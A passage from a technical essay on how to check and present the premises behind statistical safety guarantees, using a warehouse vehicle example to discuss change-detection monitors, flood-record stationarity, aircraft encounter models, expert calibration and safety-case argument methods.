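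These figures assume that the rate has already doubled when the monitor starts. If the monitor first runs for 10,000 steps at 1%, its capital shrinks to about e⁻³¹, and it then needs nearly 10,000 steps at the higher rate to recover and raise the alarm. The usual remedy, known as CUSUM, is to restart the capital at 1 whenever it drops below 1. With restarts, a false alarm will eventually happen, so the guarantee can only limit how often false alarms occur. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews results for monitors with and without restarts.

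The monitor also has to use the right threshold for the rate. The developer does not know that the old rate was exactly 1%, only that it was probably below 0.0151. A bet that is fair at 0.0151 takes about 9,500 steps to detect a rate of 0.02. If the developer has added the 20% allowance, so that rates up to 0.0182 are acceptable, the bet has to be fair at 0.0182 and detection takes more than 70,000 steps. A larger allowance protects the guarantee against more changes, but the monitor then takes longer to detect a change that exceeds the allowance.

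### Monitoring exchangeability

A developer who knows nothing about the old rate can monitor whether the outcomes are exchangeable. They should be exchangeable if the monitor uses only steps that start in the clear state and the vehicle's model is right. Even if the model is right, the full sequence of states is not exchangeable, because two conflicts never occur in a row.

A simple bet is impossible here. Let a be the monitor's gain if a conflict follows and b its gain otherwise. Exchangeability permits every constant conflict rate p, so a fair bet must satisfy pa + (1 − p)b = 0 for every p, which makes both a and b zero. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) describes the general result that a monitor using the full data has only constant martingales.

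Vovk's solution discards some of the information. For each new observation, the monitor calculates how strange it is compared with the earlier ones and converts its rank into a number between 0 and 1, called a conformal p-value, breaking ties at random. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed. The monitor uses only the p-values and, as *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) puts it, gambles against their uniform distribution. For example, it can multiply its capital by 1.5 − p each time. A p-value of 0.1 then increases the capital by 40%, a p-value of 0.9 reduces it by 40%, and the average factor is 1 if the p-values are uniform. If strange observations become more common, low p-values accumulate and the capital grows. *Betting on Moments* (2026) separates the developer's two choices, a measure of strangeness and a betting rule, both of which determine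 which changes the monitor can detect.

The other solution keeps the full data but uses an e-process instead of a fair bet. An e-process is a measure of evidence that, for each distribution the premise allows, never exceeds some test martingale for that distribution. The martingale can differ from one distribution to the next. Raising an alarm when the e-process reaches 1/α still keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α. *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023) describes an e-process that divides the probability of the data under a mixture of alternatives by their highest probability under the premise. With Markov chains as the alternatives, it passes 1,000 after 16 steps of a record that strictly alternates between 0 and 1. According to *Testing exchangeability*, this approach suits Markov dependence, while Vovk's seems particularly powerful for change points.

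Like a passed test, a monitor that has raised no alarm may have missed a change, either because the change was too recent or because the monitor's bet was designed to detect a different one. If the monitored system keeps learning, its own updates can also alter the scores. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines how useful the exchangeability premise is when the monitored learner itself produces the scores.

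### Precursors of harm

Monitoring works worst for the most important number, the danger per conflict. Suppose the new shelving raises it to 0.02. For a bet that is fair at the certified limit of 0.0053, the logarithm of the capital then grows by about 0.012 per conflict. An alarm with a false-alarm probability of 0.001 would take about 575 conflicts, including 11 or 12 collisions. The warehouse would stop the vehicle long before then, but only because a collision had already happened.

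Monitors therefore track precursors, events that are more common than harm and tend to come before it, such as conflicts, emergency stops or small distances to people. This still assumes that precursors become more frequent as danger increases, which can be false. If a dirty sensor misses half the people who step into the vehicle's path, for example, the software logs fewer conflicts, so the monitor's capital falls while collisions become more likely. More data do not correct this. The developer must know how harm comes about, or have seen enough harm elsewhere to check that precursors increase with the risk of harm.

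### Combining monitors of several premises

A guarantee depends on several premises, so the developer may want one number that covers all of them. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, propose a way to compute one for systems with neural-network controllers. They first prove that the system is safe under explicit assumptions. They then build a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that the assumption holds, and combine the estimates.

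If the proof needs two assumptions, the simplest way to combine the confidences in them is to multiply. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, which is correct if the assumptions are independent. Dependence cannot change the result much, since the probability that both hold must lie between 0.7 and 0.8. Errors in the individual confidences are a bigger problem.

A low combined confidence predicts danger only if a broken assumption usually leads to failure, and Ruchkin and colleagues make this a condition of their theory. They show that, when the combined confidence is used to predict safety, its average error is at most the sum of three terms. The first is the probability that a run is safe although the model does not cover it. The second is the probability that a run within the model is safe although it violates the assumptions. The third is the error of the combined confidence when it is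 used to predict whether the assumptions hold. Overconfidence is easier to limit because, if the assumptions are sufficient for safety, the monitor overestimates the probability of safety by no more than it overestimates the probability that the assumptions hold.

The tests of the method used two simulated systems. In one, an underpowered car must climb a hill within 110 steps, and the proof covers only the less steep of two possible hills. In the other, an underwater vehicle must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, and one of its fins gets stuck in about a third of the runs. For each system, one monitor estimated whether the starting or current state was in the region covered by the proof, and another estimated whether recent observations fitted the model of motion.

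The table shows how well the monitors separated safe from unsafe outcomes. The score is the probability that a monitor gives higher confidence to a randomly chosen safe case than to a randomly chosen unsafe one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the better single monitor | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Score of the product | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Chance of safety when the assumptions failed | 18% | 6% |
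| Product's largest overconfidence | 18 points | 18 points |

For the last row, the researchers grouped the predictions by confidence and compared each group's confidence with its share of safe outcomes. The product improved on both single monitors, though only slightly for the underwater vehicle, where a method that learned from joint data on both monitors scored 0.92. The overconfidence is too large for the monitor to confirm a guarantee of 99.2%. Tuning the monitors to be more cautious removed the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but hardly reduced it for the car, where some of the most confident predictions became less cautious. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors as "an early warning rather than a final arbiter of safety".

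The researchers calibrated each monitor by comparing its output with whether the assumption held in past runs, so the confidences also depend on the premise that later operation resembles those runs. In their survey of 104 papers, Li and colleagues likewise warn that monitors based on conformal prediction lose their validity if the data distribution shifts. In the car simulation, the researchers knew which assumptions held because they had set the steepness of the hill themselves. The warehouse log doesn't record whether the Markov property held on a given day, so the developer would have to calibrate the monitor on simulated failures and assume that real ones look similar.

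## What can domain knowledge and design supply?

Some support for the premises comes from outside the recorded data. A developer may know how part of the system works, or may arrange the data collection and later operation so that a premise holds by construction. This support depends on premises of its own, but an engineer can often check them by inspecting a machine or a procedure.

### Known mechanisms

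Measurements of the stopping distance could not rule out a sharp spike between two tested speeds. Mechanics can, at least for the brakes. If the vehicle travels at speed v, reacts after t seconds and then slows at a constant rate a, its stopping distance is

vt + v²/2a.

For a given reaction time t and braking deceleration a, each additional metre per second of speed v adds about t + v/a metres to the stopping distance. With a top speed of 2 m/s, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², that is at most 2.3 metres, so the developer can use 2.3 as a Lipschitz constant for stopping distance as a function of speed.

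The formula also reduces the possible departures to changes in t or a, and a few braking trials can measure both. If a wet floor halves a, the stopping distance from full speed rises from 2.6 to 4.6 metres, which a single trial would reveal. But the formula covers only the physics of stopping. It cannot rule out software faults like the one that added two metres at 1.35 m/s, so the developer has to examine the code. It also cannot predict how often people step into the vehicle's path.

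### Randomised actions

A hidden cause cannot influence the choice of action if the software chooses at random. Suppose the software picks slow or normal mode with equal probability in each conflict. A badly stacked pallet is then equally likely under both modes, whether or not the log records it. If 40 of 500 conflicts in slow mode end in an emergency stop, the developer can estimate that 8% of conflicts would end that way if slow mode were always used, give or take 2.4 percentage points. When the supervisor chose the mode, the developer could only place that rate between 8% and 68%.

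Randomisation also allows a test that assumes neither stationarity nor the Markov property. If the mode never makes any difference, every conflict would have ended the same way under either mode. The developer can therefore redraw the modes thousands of times on a computer and count how often the difference in outcomes between modes is at least as large as the one observed. The test's false-positive rate stays at the chosen level even if the conflict rate drifts or conflicts cluster.

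The random draw has to determine which mode is used. If the supervisor overrides it in 10% of the conflicts assigned to slow mode, nobody knows how those conflicts would have ended in slow mode, and the estimate becomes a range 10 percentage points wide. The mode used in one conflict can also affect the next, for example if a slow vehicle blocks an aisle.

Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, also point out that random assignment does not produce independent samples. If an experimenter randomly assigns 500 of 1,000 subjects to a treatment and the rest to a control group, the groups are dependent because nobody can be in both. They would be nearly independent if both were small and drawn from a much larger pool, but few experiments do this. The random draw shows what slow mode does in the logged conflicts, but whether next month's conflicts will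 be similar still depends on stationarity.

### Resets and operating limits

Resets can replace the assumption that dependence fades. Before each trial, the developer returns the vehicle to its dock, clears its memory and restarts it. If each of the roughly 1,000 missions on record had started from a reset and none had affected another, 1,000 missions without a collision would give an upper limit on the collision risk per mission of 1 − 0.01^(1/1000), or 0.46%, at 99% confidence. That is lower than the 0.8% from the world model and requires neither the Markov property nor a list of states. The developer would then need the model only for what the trials do not measure, such as the risk under a new controller.

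However, a reset restores the vehicle but not the warehouse. A badly parked forklift stays in place, and staff remember the previous run. If the developer runs 20 missions a day and all the missions on one day share an outcome, the 1,000 missions amount to 50 independent ones and the limit rises to 8.8%. Spreading the trials over more days helps more than adding trials on the same day.

Enforcing an operating domain supports coverage by keeping the vehicle in conditions like those in the record. The developer can cap the speed, fence off areas and stop the vehicle during a stocktake. In the earlier example, stocktaking contributed 1.6 percentage points to the average mission risk. An interlock that fails to stop one stocktake mission in 20 reduces this to 0.08 points, which is within the warehouse's 0.2-point margin.

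The interlock only works for conditions that the developer has thought of and that a sensor or schedule can identify. If nobody told the developer about stocktaking, the software has no rule for it. A speed cap also does not stop staff from taking more risks once they are used to the vehicle.

### The dispute over flood records

In flood protection, domain knowledge gives reason to doubt stationarity, a premise that the data often fail to reject. Engineers size an embankment for a flood that has, say, a 1% chance of occurring in any year. They estimate the size of that flood from the largest flow in each past year, which assumes that the distribution of these yearly maximums stays the same over the record and over the decades the embankment will stand. *Stationarity is dead* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2008) argued that, because of climate change, water planning should no longer assume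 stationarity by default.

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, reply that a river can change even when the process behind it is stationary. To call the process non-stationary, an engineer must describe how its statistics change as a definite function of time and justify that function with physics or other knowledge as well as data. Unpredictable change does not make a process non-stationary. For example, if the average flow fluctuates randomly around a fixed value, the combined process is still stationary but has a larger variance.

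They also argue that a non-stationary model has more parameters, so its estimates vary more, which can outweigh the reduction in bias. Suppose annual peaks have a standard deviation of σ, and an engineer with 50 years of data wants to predict the expected peak 50 years after the record ends. The average of the record has a standard error of 0.14σ, while a fitted straight line extended to that date has a standard error of 0.74σ. Even if the true trend is a straight line, the fitted line predicts better only when the trend exceeds about 0.01σ a year, or half a standard deviation over the whole record. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level detects a trend of that size only about a quarter of the time. Assuming stationarity can therefore give the better prediction even when the assumption is false, and a trend can be worth modelling even when a test would probably miss it.

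Vogel, Rosner and Kirshen (2013), in *Likelihood of societal preparedness for global change*, give a formula for the power of such a test. If ρ is the correlation between flow and time over n years, the power is

Pr( T > c − ρ√n/√(1 − ρ²) ),

where T follows Student's t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom and c is the test's cut-off. With 50 years and a correlation of 0.2, the power is 41%. If the same trend continues, the record has to reach about 72 years before the power is 80%. Vogel and colleagues point out that a missed trend leaves society under-prepared, which often costs more than preparing for a trend that does not exist. They suggest reversing the null hypothesis, as an equivalence test does.

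Published results for trend tests on flood and rainfall records are no better. *Numerical investigation on the power of parametric and nonparametric tests* (Totaro, Gioia and Iacobellis, 2020) simulated 30, 50 and 70 years of annual maxima, with parameters typical of daily rainfall. For distributions prone to extreme values, the widely used Mann-Kendall test almost always had less than a 50% chance of detecting a trend. Another test, which compares how well models with and without a trend fit the data, detected trends more often, but in 30-year series without a trend it gave false alarms up to 11.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

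For most gauging stations on British rivers, Prosdocimi, Kjeldsen and Svensson (2014) could not say whether the design standards for 2085 were cautious enough (*Non-stationarity in annual and seasonal series of peak flow and precipitation*). They estimate that settling this from a single station's data would take some hundreds of years of records. The Environment Agency's *Development of interim national guidance on non-stationary fluvial flood frequency estimation* puts the available records for England and Wales at 40 to 60 years.

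The Global Runoff Data Centre (GRDC) reports an analysis of 195 long series of annual maximum river flows from around the world. Of these, 27 showed a significant increase, 31 a significant decrease and 137 no significant change. This is evidence against a general increase in floods, but because the tests have low power, it is poor evidence that the 137 series are stationary.

In *On Critiques of “Stationarity is Dead”*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) concede that the records alone would hardly identify the effects of climate change. They argue from thermodynamics instead. A warmer atmosphere can hold more water, and warming changes snowpack, evaporation and rainfall intensity, so there is reason to expect change before any test can detect it. They agree that random variation around a trend may be stationary and that climate projections are uncertain, but they object to ignoring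 a process because its size is hard to estimate. They also note that some critics recommend assuming stationarity with a larger uncertainty than in the past. A variance that is larger in future than in the historical record is itself a form of non-stationarity.

In practice, the disagreement is therefore mainly about how much weight to give climate projections. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, recommend adjusting past observations to represent future conditions, for example where a city has grown, and then using a stationary model. Milly and colleagues would combine climate theory, models, flow data and expert opinion, and they admit that nobody has yet found a full replacement for stationarity. *Non-stationary fluvial flood frequency estimation* summarises interim guidance for engineers in England and Wales on detecting trends, fitting models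 that include them and allowing for future climate change. It reports a significant upward trend at 13% of gauging stations.

The warehouse developer can use the same reasoning. If experience elsewhere suggests that staff become bolder around vehicles, the developer should add an allowance for it now, even though the record shows no change.

### Encounters between aircraft

Aviation has long used learned world models to evaluate safety equipment. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Mid-air collisions are too rare for analysts to measure its benefit directly, so they simulate close encounters. In the late 2000s, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory learned models of such encounters from a large collection of US radar data.

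One probability table gives the starting conditions, such as altitude, speed, climb rate and turn rate. Another gives the changes over the next second, given the current values. A computer draws many encounters from these tables and runs each one with and without the avoidance system. The main result is the risk ratio,

Pr(near miss with the system) / Pr(near miss without it),

where a near miss means that the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Engineers used such simulations to evaluate ACAS X, the successor to TCAS. They had computed its alerting rules from a simpler model of aircraft motion, so the encounter models also tested whether the rules worked when aircraft behaved differently from that simpler model.

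The researchers used the radar data to help choose which variables the tables should include, scoring alternative sets of dependencies by how well they explained the data. Other premises rested on argument. The tables use only the current second, so the Markov property is part of the design. In encounters without air traffic control, the models treat the two aircraft as independent until one reacts to the other, on the grounds that neither pilot yet knows about the other. Aircraft without transponders do not report their altitude to radar, so the researchers substituted transponder-equipped aircraft flying under visual rules.

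The older models used to certify TCAS were replaced because the stationarity assumption no longer held. They did not represent the current mix of aircraft or newer flight procedures, and they missed some features of recorded encounters. Lincoln Laboratory later issued second versions of its own models too.

The risk ratio changes with the mix of encounters, even though it does not depend on how often they happen. Suppose a system prevents 95% of near misses when the other aircraft flies straight and 80% when it manoeuvres. If manoeuvring aircraft account for 10% of the near misses that would happen without the system, the risk ratio is 0.065. If they account for 30%, the same system has a risk ratio of 0.095.

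### How reliable is expert judgement?

Many of these arguments depend on someone's estimate, for instance that the interlock misses at most one stocktake mission in 20. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for testing experts who make such estimates. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the quantities of interest, and also for a set of calibration questions, often about ten, whose answers the analyst knows. For a well-calibrated expert, the true values should fall into the four resulting ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If the observed shares over N questions are s₁ to s₄ and the expected shares are p₁ to p₄, the analyst calculates

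2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + … + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

and converts it into a p-value, which is the expert's calibration score. An expert whose 90% intervals miss five of ten answers, two on one side and three on the other, scores about 0.01. The method multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and uses the product as the expert's weight in a combined estimate. Experts below a cut-off get no weight.

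In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke evaluated the method on 33 professional studies. They weighted experts by their performance on 80% of the calibration questions and tested the combined estimates on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on an index that multiplies calibration by informativeness. The advantage came from narrower ranges, since equal weights were better calibrated on the held-out questions. Most individual experts were poorly calibrated, with about seven in ten scoring below 0.05.

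A developer should therefore be wary of a single engineer's confident estimate. Passing the calibration test is also limited evidence. With ten questions, an expert whose 90% intervals contain only 70% of the true values would pass at the 0.05 level more often than not. Estimates of very small probabilities are even harder to check, because it takes thousands of answered questions to show that events an expert rates at one in a thousand happen about that often. And there may be no comparable questions with known answers for a premise such as "no hidden cause influenced the supervisor".

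### Assumptions as claims about how the data arose

Berk and Freedman argue that a researcher who applies standard formulas to whatever data happen to be available is claiming that some real process produced the equivalent of a random sample. They say the researcher should describe that process and explain why it would produce such a sample. They doubt that this is possible for most data of this kind in criminal justice research, their main subject.

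In one of their examples, probation officers decide whether to cite offenders for violations. Suppose an officer who has just issued a citation issues another in the next case with probability 0.5, and otherwise with probability 0.1. If 17 of 100 cases lead to a citation, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.038, but the correct value is 0.058. If the officer instead compares each case with one of the previous four, the correct value rises to 0.062, but the correlation between successive cases is only about 0.12, which a researcher with 100 cases would probably miss. Someone who knew how officers make decisions would have suspected the dependence without any test.

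For the vehicle, such an account would cover who decided which shifts to log, whether staff paused the logging after a frightening incident, and what nearby conflicts had in common. Berk and Freedman distrust statistical corrections for dependence because these need further assumptions that are just as hard to defend. They recommend random sampling where possible and repeating a study to see whether the results recur. The developer could choose at random which shifts to log, which would make them representative of that period, and then repeat the exercise in another month or warehouse.

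Christian Hennig defends a more permissive view, which he calls frequentism-as-model. On this view, an analyst can reason as if a repeatable random process had produced the data without believing that such a process exists. The model is a way of thinking about the situation and only has to be adequate for its purpose. Berk and Freedman, by contrast, argue that inferences to an imaginary population are themselves imaginary.

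Hennig's view suits the three-state model, which nobody believes literally. Some real conflicts are more dangerous than others, but treating them as equal does no harm as long as missions contain the same mixture as the log. To judge whether the mixture will be the same, the developer needs the kind of knowledge that Berk and Freedman ask for. When the model's purpose changes, for example because a new controller makes repeated conflicts common, the developer also has to argue again that the model is adequate.

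## How should a safety case present the premises?

The developer's knowledge of the brakes, the shelving and the staff supports a premise only if reviewers can find and challenge it. In safety-critical industries, that knowledge should be in the safety case, the document that sets out the structured argument for a system's safety.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the collision risk is below 1% per mission". The argument divides this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a test report or an analysis to support. Many developers draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Assumptions go at the side. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues give the example "All hazards are completely and correctly identified" in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*.

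Every claim in the tree needs support, so a reviewer who follows the branches down will notice missing evidence. Assumptions are exempt, so if the developer writes "the logged data are representative" in a box at the side, the tree looks complete, even though that line assumes stationarity, the Markov property, coverage and a correctly logged state. The developer doesn't have to say how large a departure from these would matter, or whether anyone looked for one. Li and colleagues likewise note in their survey that authors rarely state assumptions in a precise, testable form.

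Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an invented example of how an unsupported assumption can weaken an argument. Software testers need an oracle, a procedure that decides whether each output is correct, and the first version of the argument assumes that the oracle is right. With the probabilities they chose, an incorrect system passes its tests 33% of the time, partly because the oracle is poor. They then require evidence that the specification is clear enough to test against, which makes a good oracle more likely and lowers the figure to 13%.

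### A separate confidence argument

Hawkins and colleagues propose writing two linked arguments. The safety argument covers only hazards and how the design controls them. The confidence argument explains why anyone should believe the safety argument. The developer marks each point where the safety argument asserts something without proving it (an assurance claim point) and addresses it in the confidence argument. These points include every inference, piece of evidence and assumption, so assumptions no longer go unexamined.

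Each piece has to show that there are grounds for the assertion, that the developer has identified the remaining gaps in knowledge, and that these gaps are acceptable. A gap is acceptable if evidence against the assertion is unlikely to exist, or if a false assertion would barely change the safety argument. For a premise of the vehicle's guarantee, passing a high-power test supports the first condition, and a wide tolerance supports the second.

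In the insulin pump example, one assertion is that the design document describes the pump accurately. A patient might have modified the pump, which would make the document wrong. The developer answers that there are no reports of tampering, and that the pump's own checks would probably detect it. The first answer is weak if nobody has looked for tampering. The second is stronger because an engineer can test it by modifying a pump and seeing whether the checks detect the change.

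If a gap is not acceptable, the developer can change the design, restrict the operating conditions, add an independent argument or collect more evidence. Hawkins and colleagues also recommend checking whether several arguments share a gap. Suppose the developer supports the 0.8% bound with a second argument, that 1,000 logged missions ended without a collision. Both arguments fail if the warehouse changes next month, so the second does not cover that gap in the first.

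They accept that a large safety case may not have room for a confidence argument at every point, and suggest prioritizing the assertions that matter most for reducing risk. For a statistical guarantee, these will usually include the premises.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

A developer who writes a confidence argument may still collect only favourable evidence. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) criticises current practice for confirmation bias, arguments written after the fact and safety cases treated as paperwork. He proposes a process of looking for ways in which the system may be unsafe.

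Eliminative argumentation makes this search part of the argument. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein devised the method at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 2010s. The developer lists reasons for doubt, called defeaters, and tries to eliminate them one by one. A defeater can be a reason to think that the claim is false, that the evidence is unreliable, or that the claim does not follow even from reliable evidence. A false premise is usually the last kind, because the guarantee can fail to apply even when the log is accurate and the arithmetic is correct.

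Confidence then depends on the fraction of listed defeaters that the developer has eliminated. A developer can raise that fraction by listing trivial defeaters and eliminating them. The fraction also gives a misread sensor the same weight as a change across the whole warehouse.

Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, includes defeaters in a stricter procedure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say that several of its ideas are not new and that their contribution is to combine them. Each step of the argument can have a sideclaim, which states the conditions under which the step is valid, such as independence or the accuracy of a model. The premises of a guarantee belong in sideclaims, which, unlike assumptions in a side box, can have their own supporting arguments.

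The developer must eliminate every defeater or show that it leaves only a negligible risk. Small doubts can still add up. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that analyses code and leaves some warnings for people to review. Ten unresolved warnings might be acceptable, but a hundred would not. In the warehouse, the vehicle's bound is 0.2 percentage points below the limit, so four doubts that could each add 0.05 points are acceptable, but five are not.

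Assurance 2.0 also requires that no credible new information would change the verdict. A claim about all future missions can hardly meet this standard, because next month's log could easily contain such information. The developer can make a narrower claim, for example that the risk stays below 1% while the layout is unchanged and no monitor has raised an alarm. The safety case then has to show that the monitor works and that someone acts on its alarms.

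### A record for each premise

A short record with the same entries for every premise would make these arguments easier to check. The table gives three such records for the vehicle, assuming that each half of the log contains 500 conflicts. The supporting arguments are invented.

| | Steady conflict rate during logging | Steady danger during logging | No bolder behaviour later |
|---|---|---|---|
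| Exact statement | The probability of entering a conflict from clear was the same in both halves of the log | The last 50 conflicts were as dangerous as the 950 before them | Next month, the entry probability will be the same as in the log |
| Tolerance | A rise from 0.010 to 0.0189, if the extra events are ordinary conflicts | A danger of 0.0066 per conflict | A rise to 0.0189, on the same condition |
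| Tests, with power at the tolerance | Comparison of halves: over 99% | Collisions among the last 50 conflicts: 28% chance of seeing any | None possible |
| What the tests presupposed | Independent steps, no missed conflicts | Independent outcomes, no missed collisions | Not applicable |
| Supporting argument | Site records show no change of layout or working hours | Inspectors found no new obstructions, and brake trials gave normal results | Staff at a similar site did not become bolder in the first year |
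| Monitor and response | None, since logging is over | Daily brake check and a count of near misses; stop the vehicle if either worsens | Betting monitor on conflicts; stop the vehicle and recompute the bound after an alarm |
| Effect if false | Bound above 1% if the later probability exceeds 0.0189 | Risk of about 2% if the danger is 0.02 | Bound of about 1.5% if the probability is 0.03 |

The first premise is testable only because its tolerance depends on the developer ruling out that any of the extra events were falling pallets. Otherwise, the tolerance would be 0.00002 and the test's power barely above 5%. The record should give the reason for the tolerance as well as the number. It should also report an equivalence test, which for these data shows with 95% confidence that the rise is at most 0.0010.

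The second premise is only weakly testable, so belief in it rests mostly on trust in the inspection and the brake trials. A reviewer should therefore spend more time on those than on the test.

No test on the log can support the third premise, but it is easier to monitor than the second. A betting monitor whose bet is fair at an entry probability of 0.0189 would take about 2,400 steps, or 24 missions, to raise an alarm if that probability rose to 0.03. A comparable monitor for the danger per conflict could not raise an alarm until collisions had occurred. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* proposes marking the points where a design-time argument depends on what happens in operation and linking each to a separate operational argument. Those operational arguments could include the monitors and responses in the table.

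The three tolerances cannot be used together, because each one uses the warehouse's whole margin. If the entry probability were 0.0189 and the danger 0.0066, the mission risk would be 100 × 0.0189 × 0.0066, or about 1.25%. The developer has to divide the 0.2-point margin among the premises, which shrinks each tolerance and lowers the power at that tolerance. The developer should do this before anyone looks at the data, as with an equivalence test.

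### What doubt does to the bound

The records show where doubt remains but do not combine it with the 0.8%. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, derive the worst case. Suppose an assessor believes with probability 1 − x that the risk is below y, and is not willing to say anything more. The most pessimistic belief consistent with this puts the risk at exactly y with probability 1 − x, and makes failure certain with probability x. The probability of failure is then

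(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

With 5% doubt about the premises, the vehicle's 0.8% risk becomes 5.8%. The developer could stay within the 1% limit only if the doubt were 0.2% or less. In the earlier Bayes calculation, the chance of a harmful departure was still 2.6% after a passed test with a power of 0.9. If the developer also treats the guarantee's 99% confidence level as a degree of belief, the remaining 1% raises the risk to 1.8% before any doubt about the premises is counted.

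Bloomfield and colleagues apply the formula to a practice they have seen in real safety cases. An assessor who must show that a failure probability is below 0.001 argues that it is below 0.0001, hoping that the extra factor of ten will cover any doubts. In the worst case, this works only if the assessor is 99.91% confident in the stronger claim. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that experts would express the even higher confidence needed for stricter targets, or that anyone would believe experts who did.

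A small probability of a very high risk can also dominate the average when beliefs are less extreme. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety system after a presentation, further information and a discussion. Three had strong doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that its failure probability was below 0.01, but their beliefs implied an average failure probability of about 0.01.

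The worst case assumes that a false premise makes a collision certain, which is too pessimistic for most failures considered so far. If the developer can show that the risk would be at most h even if the premises were false, the combined risk is at most (1 − x)y + xh. The largest doubt the warehouse can accept is then:

| Highest risk if the premises fail | Largest acceptable doubt |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2% |
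| 15% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 4.8% |
| 2% | 17% |

Bloomfield and colleagues mention such limits but warn that they are harder to defend. The developer would have to derive h without using the doubtful premises, perhaps from a separate emergency brake that works whatever the world model predicts. Limiting the harm in this way may be easier than raising confidence in the premises from 95% to 99.8%.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

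Unlike the x + y − xy bound, conservative Bayesian inference takes account of evidence that arrives after the assessor states the doubt. The method goes back to *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as "I am 95% sure that the risk is at most 0.8%". Many prior distributions fit these beliefs, and together they form a credal set. The method updates each of them with the new evidence and reports the least favourable result.

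Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve this problem for an assessor who gives probabilities for several ranges of risk. In the worst prior, the probability of each range sits at a single point. For the vehicle, the 95% sits at 0.8% and the remaining 5% at some higher risk r. After k further missions without a collision, the risk for the next one is

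[0.95 × 0.008 × 0.992ᵏ + 0.05 × r(1 − r)ᵏ] / [0.95 × 0.992ᵏ + 0.05 × (1 − r)ᵏ],

and the worst r is the one that makes this largest:

| Further missions without a collision | Worst value of r | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.98% |
| 100 | 1.8% | 0.82% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.80% |

Ten missions are enough to get below the 1% limit, because a vehicle that was certain to collide would have collided on the first. The result cannot fall below 0.8%, because the assessor never claimed that the risk was lower than that. Salako and Muhammad stress that the prior that gives the lowest chance of surviving future missions is generally not the one that gives the lowest confidence in a bound, so an assessor cannot use one pessimistic prior for every question.

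The calculation assumes that the further missions are independent and all have the same risk, so it is unsuitable for some doubts about the premises. For example, if the 5% is the chance that staff will become bolder next month, collision-free missions from this month do not reduce it.

### Doubt about independent tests

Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao show what happens when the assessor also doubts independence, in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. Their model has two unknown numbers, the probability x that a test fails and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. The probability that n tests all succeed is

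(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ = x, the tests are independent and the probability is (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ = 1, all the tests have the same outcome and the probability is 1 − x for any number of tests.

If an assessor allows a 5% chance that successive results are positively correlated and a 5% chance that they are negatively correlated, the worst-case confidence that the failure probability is below 0.0001 rises at first as successful tests accumulate, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. This happens whenever the assessor gives positive correlation any chance at all, while allowing for negative correlation has no visible effect.

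A simplified version for the vehicle shows why. Suppose there is a 95% chance that missions are independent, each with a 0.8% risk of collision, and a 5% chance that they all share one outcome, which has a 2% chance of being a collision. The probability of 1,000 missions without a collision is only 0.03% if they are independent, but 98% if they share an outcome. The chance that they share an outcome therefore rises from 5% to about 10% after 100 collision-free missions and to 99% after 1,000.

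This example leaves out the possibility that a vehicle with a long record without collisions is much safer than 0.8%. Salako and Zhao's preliminary results suggest that this omission matters, because the assumption of independence makes much less difference when the assessor gives some probability to the software having no faults. The model describes only dependence between successive tests and assumes that the process is stationary, so it cannot represent a software update or a night shift.

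In a safety case, more tests of the same kind may not remove a doubt about independence. Resetting the vehicle and spreading missions over many days would give the assessor a reason to lower the 5% before counting successes.

### Should confidence be a number?

Bloomfield and Rushby report that Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence and found that every one could produce implausible results.

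Averaging confidence across claims can hide a weak claim. If two claims have confidences of 95% and 50%, their average is 72.5%. If the developer splits the first claim into ten, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although the system has not changed. In another example, a system is safe only if the list of hazards is complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, the confidence in safety that one method calculated fell only from about 90% to 86%.

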